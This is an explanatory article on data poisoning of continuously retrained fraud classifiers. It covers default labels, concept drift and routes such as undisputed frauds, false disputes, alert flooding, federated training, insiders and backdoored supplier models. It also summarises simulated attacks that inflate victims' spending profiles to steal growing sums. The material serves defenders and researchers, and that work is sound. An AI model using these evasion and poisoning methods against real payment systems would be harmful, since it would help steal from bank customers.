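# Data poisoning in continuously updated fraud detection models, and how market drift can hide it

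## How a fraud model learns from the transactions it scores

Banks, card issuers, online shops and crypto exchanges use fraud classifiers to decide whether to accept a transaction, block it or send it to a person for review. A fraud classifier is a statistical model that gives each transaction a fraud score. It learns from past transactions that the firm has labeled as fraudulent or legitimate, though some of those labels may be wrong. The model becomes less accurate as customers and criminals change their habits, so firms use continuous updating, which means refitting the model on recent data, in some cases every day.

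In a data poisoning attack, someone places transactions in the training data to change what the model learns at its next refitting. Such an attack is hard to spot in fraud detection because the data also change constantly for innocent reasons. Statisticians call that change concept drift, or drift for short.

### One bank transfer, from request to training example

Suppose a bank receives an order to send €480 from a customer's account to an account abroad. At first, the bank has little information about the transfer. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) uses records from an Italian bank that list each transfer's amount, customer number, time, IP address, recipient account number and country, connection network and session number. The bank combines these raw fields with the customer's history to compute aggregated features, such as the customer's average transfer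 over 30 days or usual number of payments per day. Knowing that €480 is four times the customer's usual amount is more informative than knowing the amount alone.

The sender chooses a transfer's amount and timing, but the bank computes the aggregated features. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) counts this as a constraint on attackers, because the features depend on the account's earlier activity. But an accepted transfer becomes part of that activity. If the customer had made ten transfers averaging €120, the €480 transfer raises the average to about €153, so the next large amount looks slightly less unusual even before the model is retrained.

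Firms differ in what they do after scoring a transaction. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a card system with five layers: checks at the terminal, blocking rules, scoring rules, the classifier, and human investigators. The classifier scores payments that the system has already authorised, and those with the highest scores become alerts. Investigators then phone the cardholder and record the answer. The online payment company Stripe runs its classifier, Radar, before the payment goes through. Radar evaluates more than 1,000 characteristics in under 100 milliseconds and blocks some payments outright, according to *How we built it*, a Stripe engineer's account from 2023.

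Blocking payments limits the feedback a fraud model can learn from. Nobody disputes a payment that never happened, so the firm can't learn from disputes whether the block was right. A talk on Stripe's models, published by InfoQ, raises the question of what a model's precision and recall are on live traffic once it is blocking payments.

In our example, the transfer scores below the alert threshold, so the bank accepts it and no investigator reviews it. After some weeks without a complaint, the bank labels the transfer "legitimate" by default. The lack of a complaint is the only evidence for this label. The bank then uses the transfer and its label to train the next update of the model. If a thief sent the €480 and the customer never noticed, the model is trained to treat a fraudulent transfer as legitimate.

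### Why accuracy misleads

Frauds made up about 0.2% of the card transactions that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, and Stripe puts the figure for online payments at around one in 1,000. When fraud is this rare, a model can classify nearly every transaction correctly and still be useless. The table uses an invented example of 100,000 transactions, 200 of them fraudulent, to compare a classifier that flags 500 transactions with a policy of accepting everything.

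| | Classifier | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 140 | 0 |
| Frauds missed | 60 | 200 |
| Legitimate transactions flagged | 360 | 0 |
| Legitimate transactions accepted | 99,440 | 99,800 |
| Recall (share of frauds flagged) | 70% | 0% |
| Precision (share of flags that are frauds) | 28% | undefined |
| False positive rate (share of legitimate transactions flagged) | 0.36% | 0% |
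| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 99.58% | 99.80% |

Because fraud is rare, accuracy favours a policy that catches none of it. A low false positive rate can also mislead, because a small percentage of a large number of payments still affects many customers. Stripe reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, about 1,000 of them fraudulent, that means about 1,000 wrong blocks. Even if Radar caught every fraud, roughly half of its blocks would hit honest buyers.

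The tightest limit is often the investigators' time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that a team could check 100 cards a day, and they judged each model by the share of those cards that turned out to be compromised. On a day with only 50 compromised cards, a model that finds 40 of them scores 40%, when the maximum possible score is 50%. Correcting for that maximum requires the true number of compromised cards that day, which the firm learns only later, if at all.

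All of these measures depend on the labels. Suppose that nobody disputes 20 of the 60 missed frauds in the table. The bank then records 180 frauds instead of 200 and measures recall at 78% when it is really 70%. The same mislabeled frauds that enter the training data also make the model look better than it is, and a reviewer who works only from the bank's labels cannot see the gap.

### Fast labels and slow labels

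The usual description of where fraud labels come from dates to *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015), and the 2018 paper develops it in full. Investigators give feedback on the alerts they check, which is recent and fairly reliable but scarce. When they confirm a fraud, they normally check the card's other recent payments too, so one detection can correct earlier mistakes.

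All other transactions get their labels later. Some cardholders find a strange payment on their statement and dispute it, but this can take a while, and the paperwork takes longer. After a set number of days, the firm treats all undisputed payments as genuine and adds them to the training set. The label delay is the time between a transaction and reliable knowledge of whether it was fraud. The 2018 paper gives one month as an example and uses 7 and 15 days in its experiments. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) still relies on the 2015 account for card fraud, in which labels arrive after several days, and contrasts it with insurance claims, where labels take months to years.

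Feedback and delayed labels differ so much that training one model on both was a mistake, at least on the European card data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their fraud probabilities. Across more than 75 million transactions, this gave more precise alerts than a single model trained on the pooled data, in which the delayed labels far outnumber the feedback. The model trained on feedback alone was good at picking out the riskiest cards but the worst at ranking all transactions, presumably because its training data contained so few ordinary payments.

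Investigators mostly label transactions that the current model already scores as suspicious, so a fraud with a low score gets no quick label. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating card fraud investigations, describes checking a random sample of accepted payments as crucial for finding fraud patterns that existing models miss. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues were sceptical, arguing that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably fine, since each such check means one fewer on a risky card. That trade-off is a reason to limit the number of random checks, but a firm that makes none has to rely on customers' complaints to find fraud among the payments it accepted.

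Newer products that prompt early refunds can also make the labels less reliable. Stripe announced in May 2026 that it can predict whether a payment will trigger a fraud warning from the card network or a fraudulent dispute, so that the business can refund it first. Such a refund may prevent the dispute that would have supplied the label. Unless the business records why it refunded the payment, the training data may show it as an undisputed sale.

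### How the model changes

The simplest way to update is full retraining, in which the firm fits a new model to its whole stored history. This keeps old fraud patterns in the data, along with habits that no longer hold. A sliding window keeps only recent days. The main experiments in the 2018 paper used eight days of delayed labels and 15 days of feedback. Time weighting keeps old transactions but gives them less weight as they age. If a transaction loses 2% of its weight each day, after 30 days it counts for 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of a new one. The speed of this decay is called the forgetting rate.

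A firm can also update transaction by transaction, which is online learning in the strict sense. Amazon has a system in production that works on this principle, and Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, give its equations. FraudFox combines the scores of a handful of separate risk models, each with its own weight *w*. When an order receives a label, the weights move:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *a* · *K* · (*z* − *y*)

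Here *z* is the label (1 for fraud, 0 for honest), *y* is the fraud probability the system predicted, *K* is larger when the system is less certain of its weights, and *a* sets how much the new order counts. If the prediction matched the label, the weights don't change. In a synthetic test with two risk models, one nearly perfect and one nearly random, Butler and colleagues swapped the two halfway through. Losses stayed high with fixed weights. The versions that updated their weights recovered, and the one that forgot old data recovered faster.

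FraudFox also gives extra weight to orders close to the line between passing and investigating, because fraudsters are expected to probe the system and then settle just below that line. This is sensible when the labels are right, but if a fraud just below the line carries the default label, the extra weight would presumably amplify the error.

Firms publish little about how often they update their fraud models. Butler and colleagues give no interval. In *Custom fraud models*, its current documentation for models fitted to a single business, Stripe promises retraining as the catalogue, customers and fraud patterns change, but gives no schedule. Stripe used to be more specific. It announced nightly training in a release carried in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, and in 2021 its product page advertised that it could retrain models every day. A training run took under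 two hours by 2023, so daily updates are feasible, but that does not establish how often Stripe retrains now. Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template* (2026) advises buyers to ask vendors how often they retrain and whether updates are continuous or periodic, and a reviewer should ask an in-house team the same questions.

Some systems update only when their performance drops or the data changes. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a language-model system for e-commerce risk that starts a new training cycle when a seven-day average of its main performance measure drops 5% below the level reached after the previous update. It learns from cases that experts have labelled, which avoids default labels but requires more human work. *ROSFD* (Yelleti, 2025) proposes a research design that trains only when a drift detector, a statistical test for change in the data or the errors,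 raises an alarm.

### What drift means

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish virtual from real drift. Virtual drift changes only *p*(*x*), the distribution of transaction features *x*. Before Christmas, for example, people buy more, in other shops and at other hours, but a given kind of purchase may be no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in October. Virtual drift can therefore set off a false alarm and a needless update while the model's decisions are still right. Real drift changes *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that a transaction with given features belongs to class *y*, fraud or legitimate, and so makes the model's decisions wrong. For example, a new scam can turn late transfers to new foreign accounts from mostly harmless into mostly fraudulent within weeks.

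Drift also differs in speed. In sudden drift, one pattern immediately replaces another, for instance after a shop opens in a new country. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate, with the old one appearing less and less often. Recurring drift brings back an earlier pattern, as holidays do each year, and a model with a short window will no longer reflect it. Korycki and Krawczyk also distinguish incremental drift, in which the data pass through intermediate stages. Drift may also be local. For example, a scam aimed at one payment method can barely change the overall figures.

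Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that a card fraud model trained on the latest transactions did better than one whose training data lagged by seven days, although no real firm would have the latest labels so soon. They also spliced together months from different parts of the year to create abrupt changes. The share of compromised cards among the alerts then fell by 12.5% for the model that relied on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the one that also used feedback.

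Default labels can produce what looks like real drift even when the fraud has not changed. Suppose 30 of 100 late transfers to new foreign accounts are fraudulent. If the bank finds every fraud, its data show a 30% risk. If 20 of the frauds go undetected and undisputed, the data show a 10% risk, and a model fitted to that data will underestimate the risk of such transfers.

### Poisoning and evasion

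Evasion means shaping a transaction so that the current model accepts it. For example, a thief who has taken over an account might keep each transfer close to the victim's normal spending. This does not change the model, and if the victim reports the fraud, the next update will include it with the correct label. Poisoning targets later models through the data used to train them. An attacker might make a series of small, real payments to a new shop so that later models score payments there as low-risk. These payments are not fraudulent, so they do not need to evade detection. Either tactic can cause adversarial drift, which is a change in the data stream caused by an attacker.

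The €480 transfer can be both evasion and poisoning, as Paladini and colleagues point out about the frauds in their simulated attacks. It is evasion because it has to get past the current classifier, and poisoning because, once accepted, it enters the training set under the wrong label. The attacker needs no access to the bank's database, because the bank attaches the label itself. If the victim reports the transfer before the next update, the model does not train on the wrong label. After a later report, the wrong label stays in the training set unless the bank goes back and corrects it. A thief who knows nothing about machine learning can have the same effect on training, although this is not poisoning in the strict sense, which requires intent.

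Lunghi and colleagues argue that production systems process so many transactions that even numerous fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to affect training, and they consider evasion the greater danger. Their argument is persuasive for the model's average behaviour, but less so for its treatment of particular customers, which Paladini and colleagues' simulated attacks aimed to change. A few accepted frauds can make up a large part of one victim's history, from which the aggregated features are calculated, even though they are a tiny fraction of a bank's half a million transfers.

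## Who can influence the training data, and how

To judge which attacks are realistic, a firm first needs a list of the ways in which outsiders can affect its training data.

### Drawing up the inventory

The fraud team can start with a single row of the training data used in the last update. They ask who chose the amount and the recipient, which earlier transactions went into the aggregated features, and what event set the label. They also ask how the row got into the training set and how much it counts there. A row with investigators' feedback usually counts for more than a row with a default label, because feedback is scarce.

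A model can also be influenced through sources other than the firm's own transactions. Banks may exchange lists of known frauds, and some use federated training, in which several institutions fit a joint model without sharing their data. A firm may also build on a model from a supplier.

| Route | What the outsider controls | Cost to the outsider | How long the effect lasts | Record that would reveal it |
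|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted fraud that nobody disputes | Amount, timing and recipient | A stolen card or account, and the risk of losing it | Until someone corrects the label or the row leaves the training window | Late fraud reports matched to rows already used in training; random checks of accepted payments |
| Late payment or support request that changes a label | The event that sets the label | The price of the goods, or some time with support staff | Until someone restores the label or the row leaves the window | A history of label changes, with times and reasons |
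| False dispute | A fraud label on an honest purchase | Little, if the bank refunds the purchase | Until the firm rejects the claim and corrects the label | Disputes per customer and per shop, checked against delivery and login records |
| Account with an honest history | The account's past, and so its aggregated features | Weeks of real payments, or the price of a bought account | For features, the averaging period; for training rows, the training window | Accounts that share devices, addresses or recipients |
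| Alert flood | Which cases fill the investigators' day | Many cards or accounts, most of which the firm will block | As long as the unchecked frauds keep their default labels | Daily alert counts, and the score at which checking stopped |
| Shared fraud list or federated training | Labels or model changes that arrive from another institution | Control of a member, or of many of its customers' accounts | Until the members retrain without the bad contribution | Each member's stored contributions |
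| Insider | Labels, data selection or training code | A job at the firm, or a stolen login | Until someone finds it | Access logs, and label changes by employee |
| Model supplier | The model that the firm starts from | Access to the supplier's training process | Possibly through many later updates | The supplier's training records, and fingerprints of the model files |

These durations assume the firm refits its model from stored data. If the model instead updates after each transaction, deleting a bad row later does not undo its effect on the model.

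### Labels that outsiders can set

Default labels are least reliable when there is no victim to report the fraud. If a criminal opens an account under an invented name, no customer will report its payments as fraud, and the firm may record the loss as an unpaid debt. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes a similar problem for an online shop that labels an order fraudulent if nobody pays for it. Paying late changes the label to legitimate, and a request to customer support can do the same.

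A wrong label can also lead to more wrong labels. If the updated model accepts more frauds of the same kind and nobody disputes those either, they enter the next training set labeled as legitimate by default. The effect can then continue after the original rows have left the training window, even if nobody makes a further effort to influence the model.

A false dispute, in which a customer reports their own honest purchase as fraud, pushes the labels in the other direction. Most of these customers presumably want their money back and aren't trying to influence the model. *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, roughly double their share a year earlier. The share of wrong labels could be higher or lower, because the survey figure measures money. PYMNTS also points out that a bank can catch a false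 dispute and still lose the money. The training label should therefore follow the investigators' conclusion, even when the bank pays the claim.

Someone could also file false disputes to harm a shop. Suppose a small shop takes 1,000 payments a month, one of them fraudulent. Ten false disputes raise its recorded fraud rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, and a model that uses the shop's fraud history as a feature will start to score its honest customers as risky. Google has seen people use its feedback systems against honest parties in this way. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a black-market post about using Google to take down a competitor, and gives revenge as another motive.

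### Account histories and investigators' time

An account with a long history without fraud affects both the model's inputs and its training data. The €480 transfer was four times the first customer's average, but it would be only 1.2 times the average on an account used for a month of €400 transfers. This advantage disappears once those transfers drop out of the 30-day calculation. The transfers stay in the training set for longer, and the model may learn from them that payments to a certain recipient are safe. If the attacker also owns the receiving account, they get most of the money back.

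People who do not want to wait can buy an account. Bursztein reports very active black-market forums for accounts and IP addresses, and says a major cause is the rate limits that firms place on each account or address. A firm might similarly limit each account's influence on its training data, which would make an attack more expensive but also increase the demand for accounts.

An attacker can affect which transactions get labeled as fraud by flooding investigators with false alerts. Suppose a team can check 100 cards a day, and someone pushes 60 decoys to the top of the list. Sixty ordinary alerts then go unchecked. If one in four of those cards was compromised, investigators miss 15 compromised cards a day, and any fraud on them that nobody disputes keeps the default label of "legitimate". Lunghi and colleagues mention attacks that use false positives to make a system unavailable. *When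 AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, warns that poisoned training data can overwhelm compliance teams with false alarms.

Decoys may do further harm when investigators review them. If the attacker owns the account, an investigator who phones the account holder will be told that the payment was genuine. The deliberately odd payment then enters the small set of investigator feedback as legitimate. This follows from how card systems collect feedback, but it is unclear how well it would work in practice. The attacker would certainly lose many accounts, since the firm will block them before an investigator calls.

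### Joint models, staff and suppliers

In federated training, a central server sends the current model to each bank. The bank retrains it on its own transactions, which never leave the bank, and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server combines these changes into the next version. Privacy and confidentiality rules prevent the server from inspecting the transactions behind a change, a limitation Zeng and colleagues call "data availability without data visibility". The server can therefore judge a bank's contribution only by its statistics.

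Suppose ten banks take part, and nine of them propose changes to one weight that average out at zero. If the tenth bank sends −3, a plain average moves the weight by −0.3. The server can protect itself with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. A malicious member can respond by staying within the honest banks' range and pushing in the same direction every round. Zeng and colleagues review several attacks of this kind. The effect of such an attack should depend on the other members. If they also see the fraud pattern that the attacker wants accepted, their own data will pull the weight back, but this will happen much less if the pattern occurs at only one bank.

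If customers poison one bank's labels, that bank can pass the effect on to a joint model in good faith. Shared fraud lists have the same weakness, but a firm that records the origin of each entry can remove everything that came from one institution. Removing one institution's contribution from a joint model generally requires retraining from an earlier version, because the contributions are mixed together.

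Staff who label cases can poison the training data without making fake payments. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). The only detailed report of poisoning concerned a partner firm's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. A fraud team that outsources its case reviews faces the same risk.

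An attacker can also work through a model supplier, a more technical route to which many organizations are exposed. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that 48.1% of 271 practitioners took models from third parties and adapted them to their own data. Such a model could contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern appears in the input. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into models that read a bank customer's purchases as a sequence of merchant codes. In one version, they changed only what a clean model had learned about a few rare codes.

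The clean and poisoned models were equally accurate on ordinary customers, so a bank that compared them on its usual test data would have noticed nothing. When the rare codes were present, the poisoned models gave the attacker's answer in 82% to 86% of cases on one dataset, but only 41% to 67% on another. The models predicted whether customers would leave the bank, their age group and their marital status, so it is unclear whether the method would get a fraud past a fraud classifier. Even the clean models were right only 55% to 64% of the time on tasks where guessing would be right about half the time. The attack also requires control of the training process, which an insider or a supplier may have but a customer does not.

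### How strong is the volume objection?

Lunghi and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that fraudsters could poison a production model: the sheer number of transactions, and the fact that the training set is generally not available online. The constraints on using stolen cards also support this doubt. Every stolen card costs money, automatic checks limit how quickly a thief can use it, and a payment that goes through may still lead to a block after an investigator reviews it.

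In a 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of practitioners said that outsiders had no access to their training data. The survey also compared practice with 16 published poisoning papers. Thirteen of them studied attacks that altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three studied attacks that altered more. For a bank that trains its model on half a million transfers, 10% is 50,000 transfers. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut recall from 88% to 47%. Flipping 5% at the same bank would mean changing 25,000 labels.

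The argument that training sets are closed is less convincing. A bank can deny outsiders access to its training data and still add every customer's payments to it each night. Only 4.8% of the practitioners in the survey worked in finance and insurance, so the 71.6% may not carry over to fraud teams. Secrecy does limit the feedback attackers get. They see whether a payment goes through, but not its score or its eventual label. Some features are also hidden from them, such as the average number of recent frauds at a terminal, an example from Lunghi and colleagues. An attacker may therefore spend months on a plan without knowing whether it is working.

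The number of transactions an attacker needs depends largely on what they want to change. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 late transfers to new foreign accounts were fraudulent. If an attacker adds 50 more frauds that nobody disputes, they are recorded as legitimate, and the recorded fraud rate for these transfers falls from 30% to 20%. With 200 undisputed frauds, it would fall to 10%. The model's overall accuracy will barely change, because 50 transfers are only 0.01% of half a million. It takes even fewer transactions to distort the record of a single customer, the target in Paladini and colleagues' simulated attacks. If someone normally makes ten transfers a month, five planted ones are a third of that month's history.

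A false dispute affects the training data more than an extra honest payment does, because fraud examples are so rare. In a set of 100,000 transactions with 200 frauds, 20 false disputes increase the number of fraud examples by 10%, while 20 extra honest payments increase the number of honest examples by 0.02%.

A model that learns exceptions easily is also more likely to pick up such a local change. In the experiment that Help Net Security published, an attack that let chosen orders through took 21 planted orders against a linear model and 12 against a more flexible one. General damage took 100 planted orders, which cut the linear model's accuracy from 91.5% to 56%, close to chance on that data, and the flexible model's from 95% to 81.5%. The absolute numbers are a poor guide to a real shop, because the dataset was small and artificial and the experimenters used their knowledge of the model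 to choose the planted orders. Still, the targeted attacks needed only about an eighth to a fifth as many orders as general damage did, a difference the volume objection doesn't account for.

Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can give the most recent data a disproportionate influence, which may reduce the number of transactions an attacker needs to plant. If, for example, transactions lose 2% of their weight each day, all past data together weigh as much as 50 days of new transactions, since 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 50. Each new transaction then has about seven times the influence it would have in a model that weights a full year of data equally. At a firm with 10,000 transactions a day, 100 planted ones would make up 0.02% of the weighted data instead of 0.003%. That is still far too little to shift the whole model, and half of the effect is gone after about 34 days unless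 the attacker keeps adding more.

A large volume of training data protects the model as a whole better than it protects the model's decisions about a particular payment method, shop or recipient country. A firm should therefore count training examples separately for each of these, and check how few accounts supply most of them. The total for the whole training set will look reassuring in almost any firm, even if some of these groups have few examples.

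### The public record

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed fraud model. The published evidence consists of experiments and warnings, and the closest real cases come from email.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. A more focused attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. Ten years later, Bursztein reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any succeeded.

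Gmail is a close parallel because the spammers tried to change the labels of a live system that learned from its users. But reporting a message as "not spam" is free, whereas a fraudster who wants a payment labelled legitimate has to get it accepted and then hope that nobody complains. False disputes are more like the Gmail campaigns because the customer's claim can set the label directly, and if the claim succeeds, the refund covers the purchase.

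Reports from other industries are sparse. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3% of respondents said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only two described poisoning. One case was the sabotage by labelling staff, and the other was too vague to interpret. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and found only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. They note that published reports often omit crucial information about the company and its AI application.

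Poisoning may be rare, because a fraudster who can already get payments past today's model has little reason to poison next month's. Grosse and colleagues also suggest that few incidents are known partly because few systems are exposed in the ways the attacks require.

Firms could also fail to recognise an attack. A fraud missed because of poisoning looks like any other missed fraud, and firms normally respond by labelling it correctly and retraining the model. Even people who work closely with a model can find it hard to establish the cause. One respondent to the 2022 survey described something like a poisoning attack, in which one over-represented family of malware had made a new model worse than the previous one, but the cause turned out to be a badly configured filter.

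A firm that identified an attack would have little incentive to publish it, since the details would show other criminals how the firm sets its labels. Lunghi and colleagues point out that confidentiality already keeps fraud researchers from sharing results. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks do not happen. Many firms may be unable to tell whether they have been attacked, because a database that overwrites old labels keeps no record of what the model was trained on.

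## How much damage a patient attacker can do

There is no public case to measure, so estimates of the damage have to come from simulations. Paladini and colleagues ran the most detailed one, attacking fraud classifiers trained on an Italian bank's transfers. They believed theirs was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection.

### Two simulated months at a bank

The main dataset holds about 476,000 transfers by some 58,500 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The bank's records contained too few real frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones until about 1% of the transfers were fraudulent, roughly five times the share in the card data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues.

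The researchers built six detectors. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) both score a transfer by adding up its weighted features. Random forest and XGBoost combine the predictions of many decision trees. The fifth was a neural network, and the sixth paired the random forest with a second network that looks for unusual transfers. Each detector retrained every week or every two weeks on the transfers it had just judged.

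In each run the attacker controlled the accounts of 30 randomly chosen customers for two months, as a criminal might through malware. The attacker could watch the victims' transfers and send new ones in their name, but could not set labels or open the bank's database. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector had only some of the victims' past transfers. One with partial knowledge also knew which features the detector used and when it retrained. One with full knowledge knew everything about the detector, including its parameters and training data. Paladini and colleagues consider this last case hardly achievable in practice.

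The attacker studies a victim's past transfers, prepares a fraudulent transfer that resembles them and tests it on a surrogate, a model the attacker built to imitate the bank's detector. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the surrogate rejected about nine in ten candidates. The attacker sends the rest to the bank. If the detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and the attacker loses that victim. If the detector accepts it, the fraud joins the customer's history and, at the next update, enters the training set as a legitimate transfer. The attacker then repeats the process to steal more money.

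Even the attacker with no knowledge had a big advantage, because it could train the surrogate on real transfers from the same bank, made in 2012 and 2013. The researchers acknowledge that such data are hard to get because banks do not publish them.

### What the attacker took

The table shows the range of results across the six detectors and three attack strategies, from cautious to greedy. The detectors had no special protection and retrained every two weeks. Each result is an average of three runs.

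| Attacker's knowledge | Money taken from 30 victims | Victims eventually protected | Submitted frauds accepted | Number of accepted frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €42,000 to €350,000 | 54% to 91% | 49% to 83% | 55 to 113 |
| Partial | €51,000 to €388,000 | 53% to 90% | 52% to 82% | 57 to 114 |
| Full | €213,000 to €1.03 million | 0% | 100% | 99 to 203 |

The numbers of accepted frauds follow from what Paladini and colleagues call the poisoning rate, the share of accepted frauds among all transfers. Their table gives values such as "425.81%" under the heading 10⁻⁴. This must mean 0.043% of all transfers, or 203 frauds, because the published values then move in steps of a third of one transfer, as averages of three runs would. If it meant 4.3%, the attacker would have placed about 20,000 frauds worth some €18 each. The poisoning rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.04% of all transfers,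 or 0.03% to 0.12% of those made during the two months of the attack.

Most of the difference in losses came from the size of the frauds. In the least damaging setting, the detector accepted 88 frauds averaging about €480. In the worst setting with limited knowledge, it accepted 114, only 30% more, but they averaged about €3,400. An alarm that counts suspicious transfers could easily miss this difference.

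Attackers who knew the detector's features gained no consistent benefit, which suggests that keeping the feature list secret offers little protection. Keeping the model itself secret seems to protect much more. Against the random forest, an attacker with full knowledge took between 4.7 and 6.3 times as much as one with no knowledge.

Greedy attackers usually took more than cautious ones, but the simulation ended after two months, which favours attackers who act quickly.

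The simulated totals depend heavily on the assumption that no victim ever complains. An account becomes safe only when the detector flags a fraud, so customers can lose thousands of euros over two months without calling the bank. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week, depending on the setting. If it grew by 50% a week for eight weeks, the first four weeks would account for only 16% of the total, so the bank would avoid 84% of the loss if every victim checked a statement and called at the end of the fourth week. Real losses might be far lower than simulated losses wherever customers get an instant message about each transfer.

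The losses were also smaller than many firms should expect because the researchers tuned their detectors to miss few frauds, which caused many false alarms. Between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers set off an alarm, whereas Stripe reports wrongly blocking 0.1% of legitimate payments. *AdvBench*, a later master's thesis by Biarese at the same university, reran the attack on detectors with different features and settings. This time the random forest flagged only 0.11% of legitimate transfers, but it also caught fewer ordinary frauds, 68% instead of 94%. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector took €3.0 million to €3.8 million from it, compared with €42,000 to €65,000 in the earlier experiment, where the random forest was one of the two most resistant detectors.

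The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to false alarms. But within the thesis, too, the model with fewer false alarms had larger losses. XGBoost, with a false positive rate of 0.15%, lost €2.1 million to €3.8 million, while a neural network with a rate of 1.5% lost €139,000 to €217,000. A firm that tunes its model to avoid flagging honest customers probably also makes the attacker's first step easier, and the rest of the attack depends on that step.

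An attacker with full knowledge can take more than €1.03 million. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's thesis from the same group, refined the method. Its attacks took between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from only 15 victims, using transfers within Italy. Transfers abroad, which the detectors treated as more suspicious, yielded about €70,000 to €175,000.

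### Does the model change, or the customer's profile?

The experiment cannot establish that retraining on bad labels caused these losses, because every run retrained the detector. Biarese notes that the thesis's software can test evasion alone by stopping at the first update, but ran only the full attack. Even that test would not have been enough, because a proper comparison needs an unchanged model that faces the attacker for the whole two months.

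The comparison matters because an accepted fraud affects both the next training set and the victim's aggregated features, and those features change immediately, even if the model never changes. Paladini and colleagues computed these features over periods of up to 30 days, excluding known frauds but including accepted ones. Ventura describes the attack partly as altering the customer's apparent spending pattern so that the theft looks like a change of habits.

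An attacker can steal increasingly large amounts even when the bank uses a fixed rule instead of a trained model. Suppose the bank accepts any transfer of up to four times the customer's 30-day average. The customer in the first example had made ten transfers averaging €120, so the €480 fraud is accepted and raises the average to €153. If the attacker then sends the maximum each time, the next four frauds can be €611, €764, €940 and €1,141, and the last is 2.4 times the first €480. The limit would stay at €480 if the bank calculated the average only from transfers it had verified. In practice, the customer's own new transfers would slow the increase, and old ones dropping out of the 30 days would speed it up.

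Some of the growth may need neither effect. The simulated attacker plans to take more in each round, so takings can rise simply because the first frauds were smaller than the detector would have tolerated. Four versions of the same attack would separate these causes:

| | Profile includes all accepted transfers | Profile includes only verified transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps retraining | Growth from the model, the profile and the attacker's plan (the published experiment) | Growth from the model and the attacker's plan |
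| Model stays fixed | Growth from the profile and the attacker's plan | Growth from the attacker's plan alone |

Until someone runs all four, the published results offer only hints, most of which point towards the profile. Detectors that retrained weekly did about as well as those that retrained every two weeks. If corrupted updates were driving the thefts, we would expect doubling the number of updates to make a visible difference. Retraining may well have mattered in one case, though. When the attacker had full knowledge, the neural network lost €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly updates and €461,000 to €555,000 with fortnightly ones.

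The small number of poisoned transfers also hints at the profile explanation. At most 203 of them entered a training set of several hundred thousand, and they gained little extra weight from being recent, because a two-month-old transfer still counted for about 72% of a new one. Logistic regression and the SVM, the only two detectors that used the gap between a transfer and the customer's 30-day average amount, had the largest losses against greedy attackers with full knowledge. That would fit the profile explanation, but they were also the two simplest models, which may have been the real weakness.

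The two explanations call for different repairs. If the model has changed, the bank can restore an earlier version or hold back doubtful training data. If only the profile has changed, an earlier version will accept the same frauds because it receives the same distorted features. The bank then has to correct the victim's history or build the profile only from transfers old enough for customers to have reported any fraud. A distorted profile endangers one customer and fades within 30 days of the last accepted fraud, while a changed model can misclassify transfers by customers the attacker has never targeted.

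### Small steps, from network traffic to payments

The idea of shifting a detector in small steps predates its use against banks. In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like on a large computer network. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network first sends some extra traffic there and increases it each week. Each week's data look only slightly unusual compared with the week before, so the detector learns to treat them as normal. The researchers called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. The gradual attack needed much less extra traffic than poisoning the detector in a single week, but it took longer.

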